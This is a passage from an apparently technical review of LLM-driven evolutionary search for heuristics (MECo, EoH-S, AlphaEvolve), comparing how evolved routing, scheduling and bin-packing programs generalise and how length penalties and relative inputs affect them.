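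MECo first evolves one population per problem. It then merges populations in pairs, for instance to write heuristics for open routes with time windows, and scores the new candidates on the two original problems separately. To choose a pair, it tests each population on the other's problem and measures how much worse it does than the population evolved for that problem. If the tested population has an average objective value of 0.90 and the population evolved for the problem has 0.80, where lower is better, the loss is 12.5%. MECo averages the losses in both directions, counting any improvement as zero, and gives priority to pairs with a small average. Finally, it selects four complementary heuristics.

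On the 12 unseen routing problems, MECo's average distance was 22.11, compared with 22.55 for the best competing search and 23.69 for always driving to the nearest customer that the rules allow. MECo's lead over the competing search, 0.44, is about the same as the standard deviation of its three runs, 0.43. The results were steadier in a second experiment, on factory scheduling, where MECo's schedules took 1,474 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the best competitor's took 1,487.

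The most convincing evidence comes from adding MECo's way of combining problems to *Evolution of Heuristics*. Across ten scheduling runs of each method, the average result on unseen problems fell from 1,556 to 1,497 (lower is better), a statistically significant difference. The original method's runs ranged from 1,500 to 1,722 and the combined method's from 1,476 to 1,509, so much of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs.

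A hand-written rule based on the "savings" method of the 1960s still beat every evolved set on four of the 16 routing problems, namely those where vehicles return to the depot and customers have no time windows. It did badly on most of the others. Search is unnecessary for those four problems, but it may help users whose routing constraints keep changing.

Xie and colleagues describe the result as needing no adaptation to the new problem, but the score they report is the best average result among the four heuristics on the test instances. With 1,000 instances and only four choices, luck adds little to that score, but the user needs some instances of the new problem to choose a heuristic. A routing search took 2.3 hours and 4.7 million tokens, compared with 0.8 hours and 3 million for *Evolution of Heuristics*.

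### Shorter programs and less information

A designer can also constrain the search by penalising long programs or limiting the inputs the evolved function receives.

One reason to prefer short programs is that, by the counting bound given earlier, they need fewer instances for the same guarantee. Georgiev and colleagues also argue that many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while countless mediocre ones may have none, so searching among programs may favour the good ones. AlphaEvolve's data-centre rule, a single line of ratios, also did well on later workloads, which supports this view.

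In other cases, short programs generalised poorly or more complex ones generalised better. The rule c14 is only a few lines long and came last on all 12 datasets, while c12, with its long chain of conditions, did much better. OpenEvolve's short program for Prism slows down sharply on large clusters. The uncertainty measures evolved with Claude generalised better than others despite their many input features. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of length, because the programs also differ in other ways. To test that effect, one could run the same search several times with and without a length penalty and compare the resulting programs on new kinds of input.

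Length is also a poor measure of how simple a rule is. One of MECo's scheduling heuristics takes about 50 lines of code, most of which work out when each job could finish. The rule itself is simply to choose the job and machine with the earliest finish, counting any set-up time twice. A length penalty can even reward an exploit. In the cache-eviction search, the mutation that disabled compression deleted a few characters, which made the program shorter. If a designer uses a penalty at all, it should be small enough to decide only between programs with nearly equal scores, and should apply only to programs that pass every output check.

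**Relative inputs** have a more predictable effect. If the skeleton divides every size by the bin's capacity before it calls the evolved function, multiplying all sizes and the capacity by 1,000 leaves the function's inputs unchanged, so the program must make the same choices, apart from rounding. With its thresholds rewritten as fractions of 150, c12 again packs the enlarged six-item list into three bins, not four.

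This repairs only failures caused by scale. On the earlier list of 30 items of size 15, with bins of capacity 50, the rewritten c12 puts two items in each bin, whereas Best-Fit fits three. A third item would leave a tenth of the bin empty, and c12 still avoids gaps of that proportion. The version by Herrmann and Pallez, which measures gaps against the smallest item, does not have this fault. The designer therefore needs some understanding of the problem to choose which quantity the inputs should be relative to. Relative inputs also rule out programs that legitimately depend on absolute values, such as a fixed delay in seconds.

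More surprisingly, Georgiev and colleagues found that showing AlphaEvolve fewer examples helped it find general constructions, even though fewer instances usually make overfitting worse. They observed this in what they call generalizer mode, where AlphaEvolve has to write one program that builds a good construction for every size *n*, and the evaluator scores the program over a range of sizes. One possible reason is that AlphaEvolve's solutions for small *n* are often optimal and show a clean pattern, whereas its best solutions for large *n* may be irregular. The finding is an observation from practice, since their controlled experiments varied the number of parallel processes and the choice of model but not the number of examples.

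The tiling problem from the Mathematical Olympiad shows the risk of scoring programs on too narrow a range of cases, since its evaluator used only perfect squares. A designer can show the model a few small solutions, which may be enough to suggest a pattern, but should score its programs on a wider range that covers every kind of case.

### What the experiments support

| Method | What improved | Origin of the test inputs |
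|---|---|---|
| Robusta | Worst case and average, on inputs that were bad for the old heuristic | Apparently the same analysis that guided the search |
| EoH-S | Average, with the best of ten chosen for each instance | New generated instances and public libraries |
| MOSAIC | Average, with the best of three or five chosen for each instance | Separate generators and 22 public maps |
| MECo | Average on new combinations of rules | Problem variants that the researchers defined |
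| Relative inputs | Same choices at every scale | No test needed, because it follows from the design |
| Length penalty | Nothing measured | – |

Only Robusta was designed to improve the worst case, and nobody has yet searched for inputs on which its new heuristics perform badly. The evidence for the other three evolved systems is about average performance, which can improve while performance on rare inputs gets worse. Of the methods here, only AIChilles's penalties involved a new attack on each new candidate, and they caused the clearest loss in performance.

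EoH-S is also the only one of the four systems that other research groups tested in these studies, with mixed results. In Gungordu and colleagues' experiments, it was the strongest of the older methods on the round-trip problem with GPT-4o-mini, but two others beat it at 100 cities with GPT-5-nano. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, it ranked in the middle on both routing and scheduling, but their test used one heuristic for all instances of a problem, which removes the advantage of having a set of heuristics.

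A complementary set of programs therefore has the best support when a designer has varied inputs and time to run several programs on each. Building one requires little change to an existing search beyond storing each candidate's score on every instance. When only one program can run, there is better evidence for using varied selection instances and relative inputs than for a more elaborate search.
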